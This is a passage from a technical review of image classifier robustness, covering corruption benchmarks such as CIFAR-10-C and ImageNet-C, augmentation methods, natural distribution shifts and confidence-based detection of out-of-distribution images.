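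Pretrained networks differ in how much they rely on fine detail. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) fine-tuned several versions of CLIP on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly their outputs responded to changes at different frequencies. A vision transformer version responded about three times as strongly to low frequencies as to high ones. The ratio was 1.6 for a ResNet-50 version and 0.6 for a ResNet-101 version. These ratios suggest that the transformer should cope better with noise than the ResNets, but noise was still the worst group of corruptions for *Mint*'s version of CLIP, which is also a vision transformer.

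DINOv3 is a large network that learned from images without labels, and its published corruption results are on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) describes training only a simple final layer on top of the unchanged network. DINOv3 was the most robust to corruptions of the networks compared this way.

New training methods for small networks have brought modest gains on CIFAR-10-C. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for settings of the network's adjustable numbers where small changes to them do little harm. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) introduces a variant, XSAM, and tests it with a ResNet-18 on all 19 corruption types:

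| Group | Ordinary | SAM | XSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 48.9% | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| Blur | 28.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Weather | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.2% |
| Digital | 14.2% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| Overall | 25.2% | 23.4% | 23.2% |

*ODF-Net* changes the network's design and trains it for 40 epochs (passes through the training images) without corrupted images. On defocus blur, its modified ResNet-50 had an error of 21.3%, compared with 25.6% for the ordinary version.

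These methods avoid heavy augmentation, so they could be combined with AugMix rather than compete with it directly. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests such a combination on ImageNet-C. Early in training, its method keeps the half of the filters in the network's first layers whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the filters it kept. Adding this method to AugMix lowered the normalised mCE from 72.8% to 68.1%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 76.2% to 74.9%. The AugMix paper reported an mCE of 68.4% for AugMix alone, so much of the apparent gain depends on the weaker AugMix result used for comparison.

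### How close CIFAR-10-C is to its ceiling

The best RobustBench networks have little room to lower their mCE. Corruption removes information from an image, so a network's mCE is unlikely to fall below its clean error. The pruned ensemble has an mCE of 7.2% and a clean error of 3.4%, which leaves at most 3.8 points to gain. Sampling error at this error rate can be as large as 0.26 points, so a lead of 0.1 points over the current best could be due to chance.

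The room that remains is mostly at the higher severities, as Kireev and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 show:

| Training | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.9% | 12.4% | 17.7% | 23.8% | 30.8% | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 5.0% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| AugMix with RLAT | 5.2% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 16.7% |

With AugMix and RLAT, the error at severity 1 is 1.5 points above the clean error, but at severity 5 it is still more than three times the clean error. Some of the mistakes at severity 5 may be on images too damaged for anyone to recognise.

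The benchmark therefore barely distinguishes between networks trained with heavy augmentation, at least by overall average error. It still distinguishes between methods that train without such augmentation, and between pretrained networks used without CIFAR-10 training, whose errors on noise remain around 45% to 65%.

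## Whether low corruption error carries over to other changes

A network trained with AugMix misclassifies far fewer corrupted CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary one, even though AugMix leaves out the test corruptions. The evidence suggests that whether this improvement extends to corruptions outside CIFAR-10-C depends largely on how closely they resemble something in the training images.

### Training on one kind of damage

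Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks on distorted photographs of 16 broad classes, such as dog, car and chair. A network trained on one distortion did better than people on that distortion, but usually gained little on the others and sometimes got worse. This was clearest with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. The two look much alike to people, but networks trained on either one were close to chance on the other.

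Training on more types of distortion did not make a network robust to an unseen one in experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. They trained a network on eight distortions but left out one of the two noise types. The network did well on all eight but correctly classified only 11% to 14% of images with the missing noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The strength of the noise probably made these failures more extreme. The salt-and-pepper noise replaced between 10% and 95% of the pixels, while impulse noise, a similar corruption, changes at most 7% of the values in CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues' training with Gaussian noise greatly reduced the error on this milder impulse noise.

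### How similar augmentations are to the test corruptions

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) begins with a small experiment on motion blur, in which some networks were trained on geometric changes, such as shifts, and others on colour changes. No network saw motion blur in training, but those trained on geometric changes did much better on it than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did not. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, as AugMix does, and overlaid shifted copies look blurred. Training images can therefore resemble a corruption even when that corruption is left out of training.

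To measure this resemblance, they used the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the numbers it computes just before the logits. For any image change t, they calculated its average effect on these features:

f(t) = average over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

Two changes are similar if their values of f are close together. An augmentation method generates many different changes, so Mintun and colleagues took the one nearest to the corruption:

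minimal sample distance = smallest distance between f(a) and the average f(c), over 100,000 sampled augmentations a

The average covers 100 random versions of the corruption c. The measure uses the nearest augmentation because a few similar training images can be enough to keep the error low. In networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images fell almost to zero.

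They then combined nine simple operations in every possible way, which gave 512 augmentation methods, and trained a network with each. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

A correlation alone could have other causes, but Mintun and colleagues also ran an experiment. They sampled 100,000 of AugMix's augmentations and trained networks on small selections of them. Training on about 100 of those closest to the test corruptions slightly beat ordinary AugMix. Choosing the most distant ones instead lowered accuracy by around 5 points.

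### CIFAR-10-C-bar

If augmentations work by resembling the test corruptions, they should help less against corruptions of a different kind. Mintun and colleagues built two new test sets to check this, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar, whose symbols have a bar over the final C. The procedure had three steps:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, with ten severities each.
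2. They sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions. An ordinary network's average error on each set had to be within one percentage point of its error on the original benchmark.
3. They measured how far each new corruption was from the nearest original one, using the same features, and kept the ten that added most to the distance.

They fixed this procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed. The ten corruptions in CIFAR-10-C-bar include ripples, sparkles, lines, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, and colour fringes like those from a poor lens.

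The next table gives plain average errors. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images. DeepAugment passes the training images through another network whose internal values are randomly distorted.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
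| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | not tested | not tested | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On CIFAR-10, AugMix's gain over the ordinary network shrank by about 30%, from 15.9 to 11.1 points. Patch Gaussian lost two thirds of its gain and fell behind AutoAugment. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five ImageNet networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation. The errors of these networks changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from the old set of corruptions to the new one, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

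The averages still overstate how well Patch Gaussian handles new corruptions, because one of the ten, "blue noise sample", is conceptually similar to impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their distance measure may have failed on it. Patch Gaussian lowered the error on this type from 42.9% to 9.0%. Averaged over the other nine types, its error is 25.5%, no better than the ordinary network's 25.4%, while AugMix's is 16.7%. Patch Gaussian also raised the error on colour fringes from 42.9% to 59.5%.

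Newer methods can lose their gains too. Yang and colleagues' training method, which replaces the filters most sensitive to corruption, lowered the normalised mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 72.4% on ImageNet-C, but only from 79.4% to 78.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. When they added it to AugMix, the mCE fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but rose by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix alone, however, kept its full gain over the ordinary network, lowering the mCE by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. A gain on the original benchmark may therefore carry over completely, partly or not at all, and finding out requires a test on different corruptions.

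Mintun and colleagues compare corruption robustness to a learning task in which the augmentations are the training set and the 15 corruption types are the test set. Fifteen is a very small test set. They recommend choosing settings on one group of corruptions and testing on a dissimilar group. The four original validation types are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

### Photographs that nobody corrupted

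All of these corruptions are computer-generated. Rohan Taori and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They called a shift natural if its test set used only unmodified images. These shifts included ImageNetV2, objects photographed in varied scenes, and video frames.

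They measured each classifier's effective robustness, which is its distance above the line that links test accuracy to accuracy under shift.

Among the classifiers with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, it was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but training on those corruptions did not make networks substantially more robust to the new datasets.

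Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, though unevenly. The best network trained this way reduced the expected accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, showed no improvement.

Effective robustness can also be misleading on its own. In a test that used the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were still 8.5 points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training, because they had lost more accuracy on normal images than they gained in stability.

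In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about corruption benchmarks. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs of 100 ImageNet classes from Flickr and compared errors on them with errors on ImageNet-C's four blur types. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Error on artificial blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
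| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Adversarial | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| Ten times more labelled images | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but the gains on real blur are smaller. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error by 20 points on artificial blur and by 7 on real blur. With only 1,000 photographs, each error has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The 7-point gain is probably too large for that.

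Hendrycks and colleagues also made ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%, with almost no change in clean error.

Augmentation reduced error only slightly on other shifts. A classifier trained to recognize types of shop in North American street photographs had an error of 27.2% on similar images and 56.7% on images from France. AugMix lowered the error on the French images only to 55.4%. On clothing photographs with a different zoom, viewpoint or amount of occlusion, no method did much better than its performance on ordinary images predicted.

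### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict mainly because the studies tested different changes. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary, undamaged photographs, so the ability to classify blurred images helps little there. Real blur resembles the artificial blur in ImageNet-C, and the renditions in ImageNet-R have unusual textures, which varied augmentation also produces. Mintun and colleagues propose this kind of similarity as an explanation for the conflict, although they did not test it on real photographs.

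Differences in method matter less. Taori and colleagues corrected for clean accuracy, and higher clean accuracy could explain some of the gains that Hendrycks and colleagues found with larger networks. It cannot explain the gain from DeepAugment with AugMix, because that network's clean error on ImageNet was slightly higher than the ordinary network's (24.2% compared with 23.9%). When Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-R, they found that this combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, so the two groups' results on shared data agree.

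Their broader conclusions are also compatible. Average performance across many corruptions is a poor general measure of robustness to natural shifts, but it can indicate how a classifier will handle similar corruption in real images. For example, low error on CIFAR-10-C is some reason to expect fewer mistakes on blurred photographs of dogs, but very little reason to expect fewer on photographs of dogs in unfamiliar surroundings.

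### More realistic damage

Real damage often depends on the scene. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the fog in CIFAR-10-C is a random cloud pattern that ignores distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, created 20 corruptions, most of which use the three-dimensional layout of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical formula:

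new value = t × value + (1 − t) × A, with t = exp(−β × d)

A is the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β at 0.05 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 61% of its original light, and one 50 metres away keeps 8%. Likewise, the motion blur is weaker for distant objects, and the focus blur leaves part of the scene sharp. Ordinary photographs do not record distances, so for ImageNet a network estimated them.

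Kar and colleagues checked the realism of the focus blur by comparing it with blur from Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for photorealistic effects. They used 200 images and a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces. Its errors on the two kinds of blur had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ordinary defocus blur. This supports the method, but the After Effects blur is also simulated, and the network was not a classifier.

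For ImageNet classifiers, results on the 3D corruptions were broadly similar to those on ImageNet-C, with some differences. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D corruptions. A method that trains on adversarially chosen noise beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on the 3D corruptions.

Another approach is to classify damage by where it comes from. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, describe each type by its visible effect and by its main source:

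- the environment, such as fog;
- the sensor or lens;
- image processing, including compression;
- transmission or a fault elsewhere in the system.

Combining sources and effects gives 12 groups. Blur, for instance, can come from a badly focused lens, movement during the exposure, or smoothing by the camera's software. These blurs look similar but vary differently across the image and with the camera's settings, so a classifier that is robust to one may not be robust to another. A benchmark's "blur" score may cover only one of these sources.

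Becker and colleagues applied the scheme to a test set for programs that locate objects in images. The test set combines 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions, 24 distortions from research on perceived image quality, and 16 simulated camera or system failures. The scheme can show which sources of damage a benchmark omits, but it does not predict how well a classifier will handle them.

Fewer tests use real cameras. In the street-photograph experiment, switching to an older camera system raised the ordinary network's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%. AugMix's error rose from 26.6% to 28.0%, so its advantage was 0.6 points with both cameras. This was a mild test, since Hendrycks and colleagues could find no obvious visual difference between the two sets of images. A dirty lens or a failing sensor could affect a classifier much more.

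### From small images to large ones

Most of the evidence on natural shifts comes from ImageNet, so it applies to CIFAR-10-C only if results on small images also carry over to large ones. In Mintun and colleagues' experiments, AugMix cut the average error by 59% on CIFAR-10-C (from 27.0% to 11.1%) but by only 15% on ImageNet-C (from 58.1% to 49.2%). Patch Gaussian cut it by 37% on CIFAR-10-C and 15% on ImageNet-C. AugMix therefore did clearly better than Patch Gaussian on small images but only about as well on large ones, although both still beat AutoAugment and ordinary training there.

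Besides having larger images, ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and its corruptions use stronger settings. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the smaller gain is due to image size, but it does show that gains on CIFAR-10-C are a poor predictor of the size of gains on ImageNet-C. This is consistent with Hendrycks and Dietterich's early warning about relying on CIFAR-10-C.

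### Corruptions that are no longer new

Researchers can check whether the test corruptions are new to a network trained only on CIFAR-10 by listing the augmentations used in its training. Large pretrained networks such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to networks trained on large collections of web images. First, they searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Second, the accuracy of many recent networks had levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on their own, more artificial distortions. Third, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is larger when the features of two image collections differ more, was about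 40 between LAION images and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION images and the new distortions.

None of this proves that exposure caused the high scores. The examples show that such images exist, but not how many a network needs. High accuracy could also come from better general recognition. The FID reflects any difference between the collections, including their subjects. Exposure does not guarantee success, since *Mint*'s version of CLIP got more than half of the noisy CIFAR-10-C images wrong. CLIP works on larger images, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged, which turns each noisy pixel into a coloured block. Such blocks may be rare on the web.

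The same uncertainty applies to natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a billion Instagram images lowered a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so that network may have already seen images like those in ImageNet-R. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ten times more labelled ImageNet images lowered its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

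Li and colleagues designed LAION-C around distortions that are unlikely to appear even on the web. The six distortions include mosaics made from other pictures, bent vertical lines, stickers and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. To check that the images were still recognisable, they trained one large network on the distortions. The table gives its accuracy before and after this training.

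| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The images thus contain enough information for much higher accuracy than the network first achieved. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best networks roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better on the other three distortions. These networks had probably never seen such images, so at least some of their robustness carries over to unfamiliar distortions.

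A low error on CIFAR-10-C still shows that a network pretrained on web images can handle those 15 corruptions, which is useful if they occur in practice. Testing how it handles unfamiliar corruptions requires distortions that its training images are unlikely to contain, and these become harder to find as training sets grow.

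## How confidence scores are used to detect outlier images

A CIFAR-10 classifier has to assign one of its ten classes to any image, even one of an apple, which belongs to none of them. To flag such outliers, researchers add a detector that checks a confidence score before anyone relies on the predicted class. Most of these scores are based on numbers the classifier already computes. The scores tend to be higher for in-distribution images, which share the source and classes of the training images, than for outliers, but ordinary training does not optimize for this difference or guarantee it.

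### Score, threshold and flag

The detector takes three steps for each image x:

1. Compute a confidence score s(x).
2. Compare the score with a threshold t.
3. Flag the image as an outlier if s(x) is below t, and otherwise keep the predicted class.

The threshold can be set without any outlier images. A common choice is the confidence score that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed, so the detector wrongly flags about 5% of new images from the same source. The number of outliers it misses varies with the type of outlier.

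Suppose the score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class, and the detector flags images that score below 0.70 as outliers. If the classifier labels two apples as automobiles, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.90, the detector flags the first and misses the second. A threshold of 0.95 would catch both apples but also reject more real automobiles. The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold because it measures how well the score separates outliers from in-distribution images over all thresholds.

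### Good rankings from wrong probabilities

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for outlier detection. They trained classifiers without outliers, then compared the MSP on test images with the MSP on outliers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the outliers were scenes from the SUN collection and images of Gaussian noise. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the outliers included printed letters from notMNIST.

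| Training data | Outliers | AUROC | Mean MSP of the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 85% | 92% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier gave its predicted class an average probability of 72% on scene images, although none of its ten classes was correct. Yet a random CIFAR-10 test image had a higher MSP than a random scene image 95% of the time. Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every in-distribution image had an MSP of 99% and every outlier had an MSP of 98%, the AUROC would be 100%, even though the classifier would be far too confident on the outliers.

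The MSP also tends to be lower on in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 93% for separating correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from misclassified ones. A low MSP alone therefore does not distinguish an outlier from a difficult photograph of a known class.

### Scores from the logits

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Two later scores retain it:

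MSP = exp(largest logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

maximum logit = the largest logit itself

energy score = ln(sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

The energy score is the negative of a quantity called energy, so a higher score again means more confidence. Taking the logarithm of the MSP formula shows how the three are related:

energy score = maximum logit − ln(MSP)

When the MSP is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the energy score nearly equals the maximum logit.

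ODIN, another early method, keeps the softmax but first divides the logits by a temperature T, usually much larger than 1:

scaled MSP = exp(largest logit ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all classes

Before computing this score, ODIN also changes the image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence. This change is meant to raise the score more for in-distribution images than for outliers.

The next table gives the four scores for three images and a classifier with three classes.

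| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score | Scaled MSP (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 6 | 6.02 | 0.439 |
| 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | 3 | 3.02 | 0.439 |
| 6, 3, −6 | 0.953 | 6 | 6.05 | 0.490 |

Two images with logits (6, 2, 1) and (3, −1, −2) have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP) because the differences between their logits are the same. The maximum logit and the energy score are about half as high for the second image. This helps detect outliers if they tend to produce lower logits across all classes.

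Temperature scaling can't separate those two images, but it can change the order of others. At T = 1, the image with logits (6, 3, −6) has the lowest MSP because its second logit is fairly close to its first. At T = 10, its very low third logit has more effect on the score, so the same image has the highest MSP.

No formula is best for every network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and finds that a method's success depends strongly on how the network was trained.

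### Scores from distances between features

Other scores use the features, the numbers a network computes just before the logits. A typical ResNet-18 has 512 features but only ten logits for CIFAR-10, so many changes in the features leave every logit the same. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) points out that such changes can't affect the energy score but can affect a score based on the features.

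The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features f lie from the nearest class average:

Mahalanobis score = −[smallest value over classes c of (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ]

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how widely the features spread in each direction. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25 around a class average of (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis scores are −(4 ÷ 4) = −1 and −(4 ÷ 0.25) = −16, so the second point is much more unusual.

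The nearest-neighbour score makes no use of class averages:

nearest-neighbour score = −(distance from f to the features of the k-th nearest training image)

Nearest-neighbour scoring suits classes whose features form several separate groups. If dogs on grass and dogs in snow form two groups, the average for "dog" may lie in the empty space between them. An outlier there looks normal by its Mahalanobis score, because it is close to the average, but not by its nearest-neighbour score, because it is far from the training images. However, the detector must store the features of the training images and search through them.

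Distances also depend on the overall size of the features, which can vary for reasons unrelated to outliers. When some classes had far fewer training images than others, *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* found that the rare classes had features 1.13 to 1.49 times as large. This could make their images look like outliers under a distance score. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, trace much of the Mahalanobis score's uneven performance across networks to such differences in size. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length largely corrects this unevenness.

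### Outlier exposure

All of these scores work with an ordinary classifier. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, changes the training instead. The network trains on labelled images as usual and also on a set of sample outliers, for which the target is an equal probability for every class:

total penalty = average penalty on labelled images + α × average penalty on sample outliers

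The weight α sets the importance of the second term. For a sample outlier and K classes, the penalty is:

penalty = −[ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_K)] ÷ K

With ten classes, the penalty on a sample outlier is lowest, at 2.30, when the network gives every class a probability of 10%. It rises to 4.15 if the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%. Training therefore pushes confidence down on the sample outliers, and the hope is that confidence will also fall on other kinds of outliers.

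How well this works depends on the sample outliers. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used a very similar method with blurred random noise as the sample outliers. In a second version, they searched for small changes to each noise image that made the network as confident as possible, and penalised its confidence on the changed images. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for CIFAR-10 networks.

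| Outliers in the test | Ordinary training | Trained with noise | Trained with worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

Training the network on noise made noise easy to detect and helped considerably with house numbers, but it did not help detect CIFAR-100 images or classrooms, which have more in common with CIFAR-10 photographs. The protection can be narrow. On altered noise, the AUROC was 3.2%, meaning the network was almost always more confident on these images than on real CIFAR-10 images, even though it had been trained on the unaltered noise. The clean error hardly changed in either version.

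Photographs are a more obvious choice of sample outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with sample outliers from 597 other classes. Detection improved on most outlier datasets but not on MNIST digits, which look unlike photographs. The training also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, so a network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images may be worse at classifying a blurred photograph of a dog.

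Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In some applications, a broad set of examples doesn't exist. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting defects in industrial machines from sound recordings.

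### High confidence far from the training images

Hein and colleagues proved that networks built from ReLU units can be extremely confident about inputs very far from their training data. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

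Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class k has the form:

logit of class k = α × (v_k · x) + a_k

Within the region, v_k and a_k are fixed. For almost every x, one class has the largest v_k · x, provided that no two classes have the same v_k. Its lead over the other classes grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if there is only one other class and the lead is 0.5 × α, the probability is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10.

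Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the logits by T only means that a larger α is needed to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, an older design whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points. Far from all these points, such a network gives every class nearly the same probability.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then cut all pixel values back to the valid range. The network, trained normally, was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting valid images. Training with worst-case noise reduced that share to 3.4%. However, few users would encounter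 artificial images like these.

### Why softmax confidence often works

The MSP often detects outliers well on photographs, even though the theorem suggests it should be almost useless. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) found published AUROCs of 75% to 99% for plain softmax confidence, and more elaborate methods typically added only 1 to 5 points. The paper proposes two explanations for why softmax confidence works this well.

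One reason confidence scores can detect outliers is the arrangement of the classes in the final layer. Each class has a weight vector, and its logit is large when an image's feature vector points the same way. Training tends to spread the weight vectors evenly, so that with three classes they are about 120 degrees apart. This leaves a wide area of low confidence between the classes, where outliers can fall. Pearce and colleagues tested this by fixing the weight vectors of a small network in several arrangements and training the rest of the network on three MNIST digits. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy, but the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing as outliers was high only if the vectors were evenly spread or free to adjust during training.

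The other explanation is that the earlier layers act as a filter. They respond strongly to patterns that distinguish the training classes, such as wheels or ears. An outlier usually contains fewer of these patterns, or contains them in unusual combinations. Its features are therefore weaker and point less clearly towards any class. For evenly spread arrows of length one, Pearce and colleagues derive an approximate formula:

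MSP ≈ 1 ÷ [1 + (K − 1) × exp(−r × (1 ÷ (K − 1) + q))]

K is the number of classes, r is the overall strength of the features, and q is the cosine of the angle between the features and the nearest arrow, so q equals 1 when they point in the same direction. With ten classes, an image with r = 10 and q = 0.9 has an MSP of 99.96%. Halving r to 5 and lowering q to 0.5 reduces the MSP to 70%. That is high for an image that belongs to none of the classes, but low enough to rank the image below most in-distribution images.

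High confidence can pick out digit-like patterns even among random images. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on images of digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then tested it on about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all contained shapes that resembled digits.

This also explains why the theorem doesn't apply well to ordinary outliers. Multiplying an input by a large number strengthens its features without changing their direction, but an unfamiliar photograph has the same brightness range as a familiar one and usually has weaker features.

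Pearce and colleagues then investigated what causes the remaining mistakes by training ResNet-18 networks on each of five datasets, using the other four as outliers. Softmax confidence, measured by how evenly the probabilities were spread, had an average AUROC of 88.4%. A score based on how densely the training features filled the area around an image reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gap to outliers in areas of very high softmax confidence and to in-distribution images that are ambiguous between classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, between 92.6% and a perfect score, to outliers whose features coincide with those of training images.

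No score calculated from the final features can correct that kind of overlap. The 7.4 points are probably an overestimate, because they include any error caused by flaws in the density estimate. A pretrained network, fine-tuned on five datasets as different as satellite images and pet photographs, had an AUROC close to 100% with the density score. Pretraining may have given it a wider range of features, but pets are also easy to tell from satellite images.

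### When outlier detection is learnable

A more general question is whether any algorithm could detect outliers after seeing only in-distribution images. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call the task learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training images, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every combination of in-distribution images and outliers in a given family.

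Researchers have proved that no algorithm can learn from the training images alone to make the best decisions for every combination of in-class images and outliers, because the two groups can overlap. Suppose a small, unclear image could show either a horse, which is a CIFAR-10 class, or a donkey, which is not. Flagging the image as an outlier may be the best decision if most outliers are donkeys, but accepting it is best if all outliers are landscapes. The training images are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from them can't make the right decision in both.

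Fang and colleagues showed that outlier detection can remain unlearnable even when the outliers don't overlap with the known classes. A finite training set never shows the full range of the known classes, so it may not be enough to determine whether an unfamiliar image is a new kind of horse or an outlier. A later version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the images. Both versions identify conditions under which detection is learnable, such as outliers that clearly differ from the known classes in content and style, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

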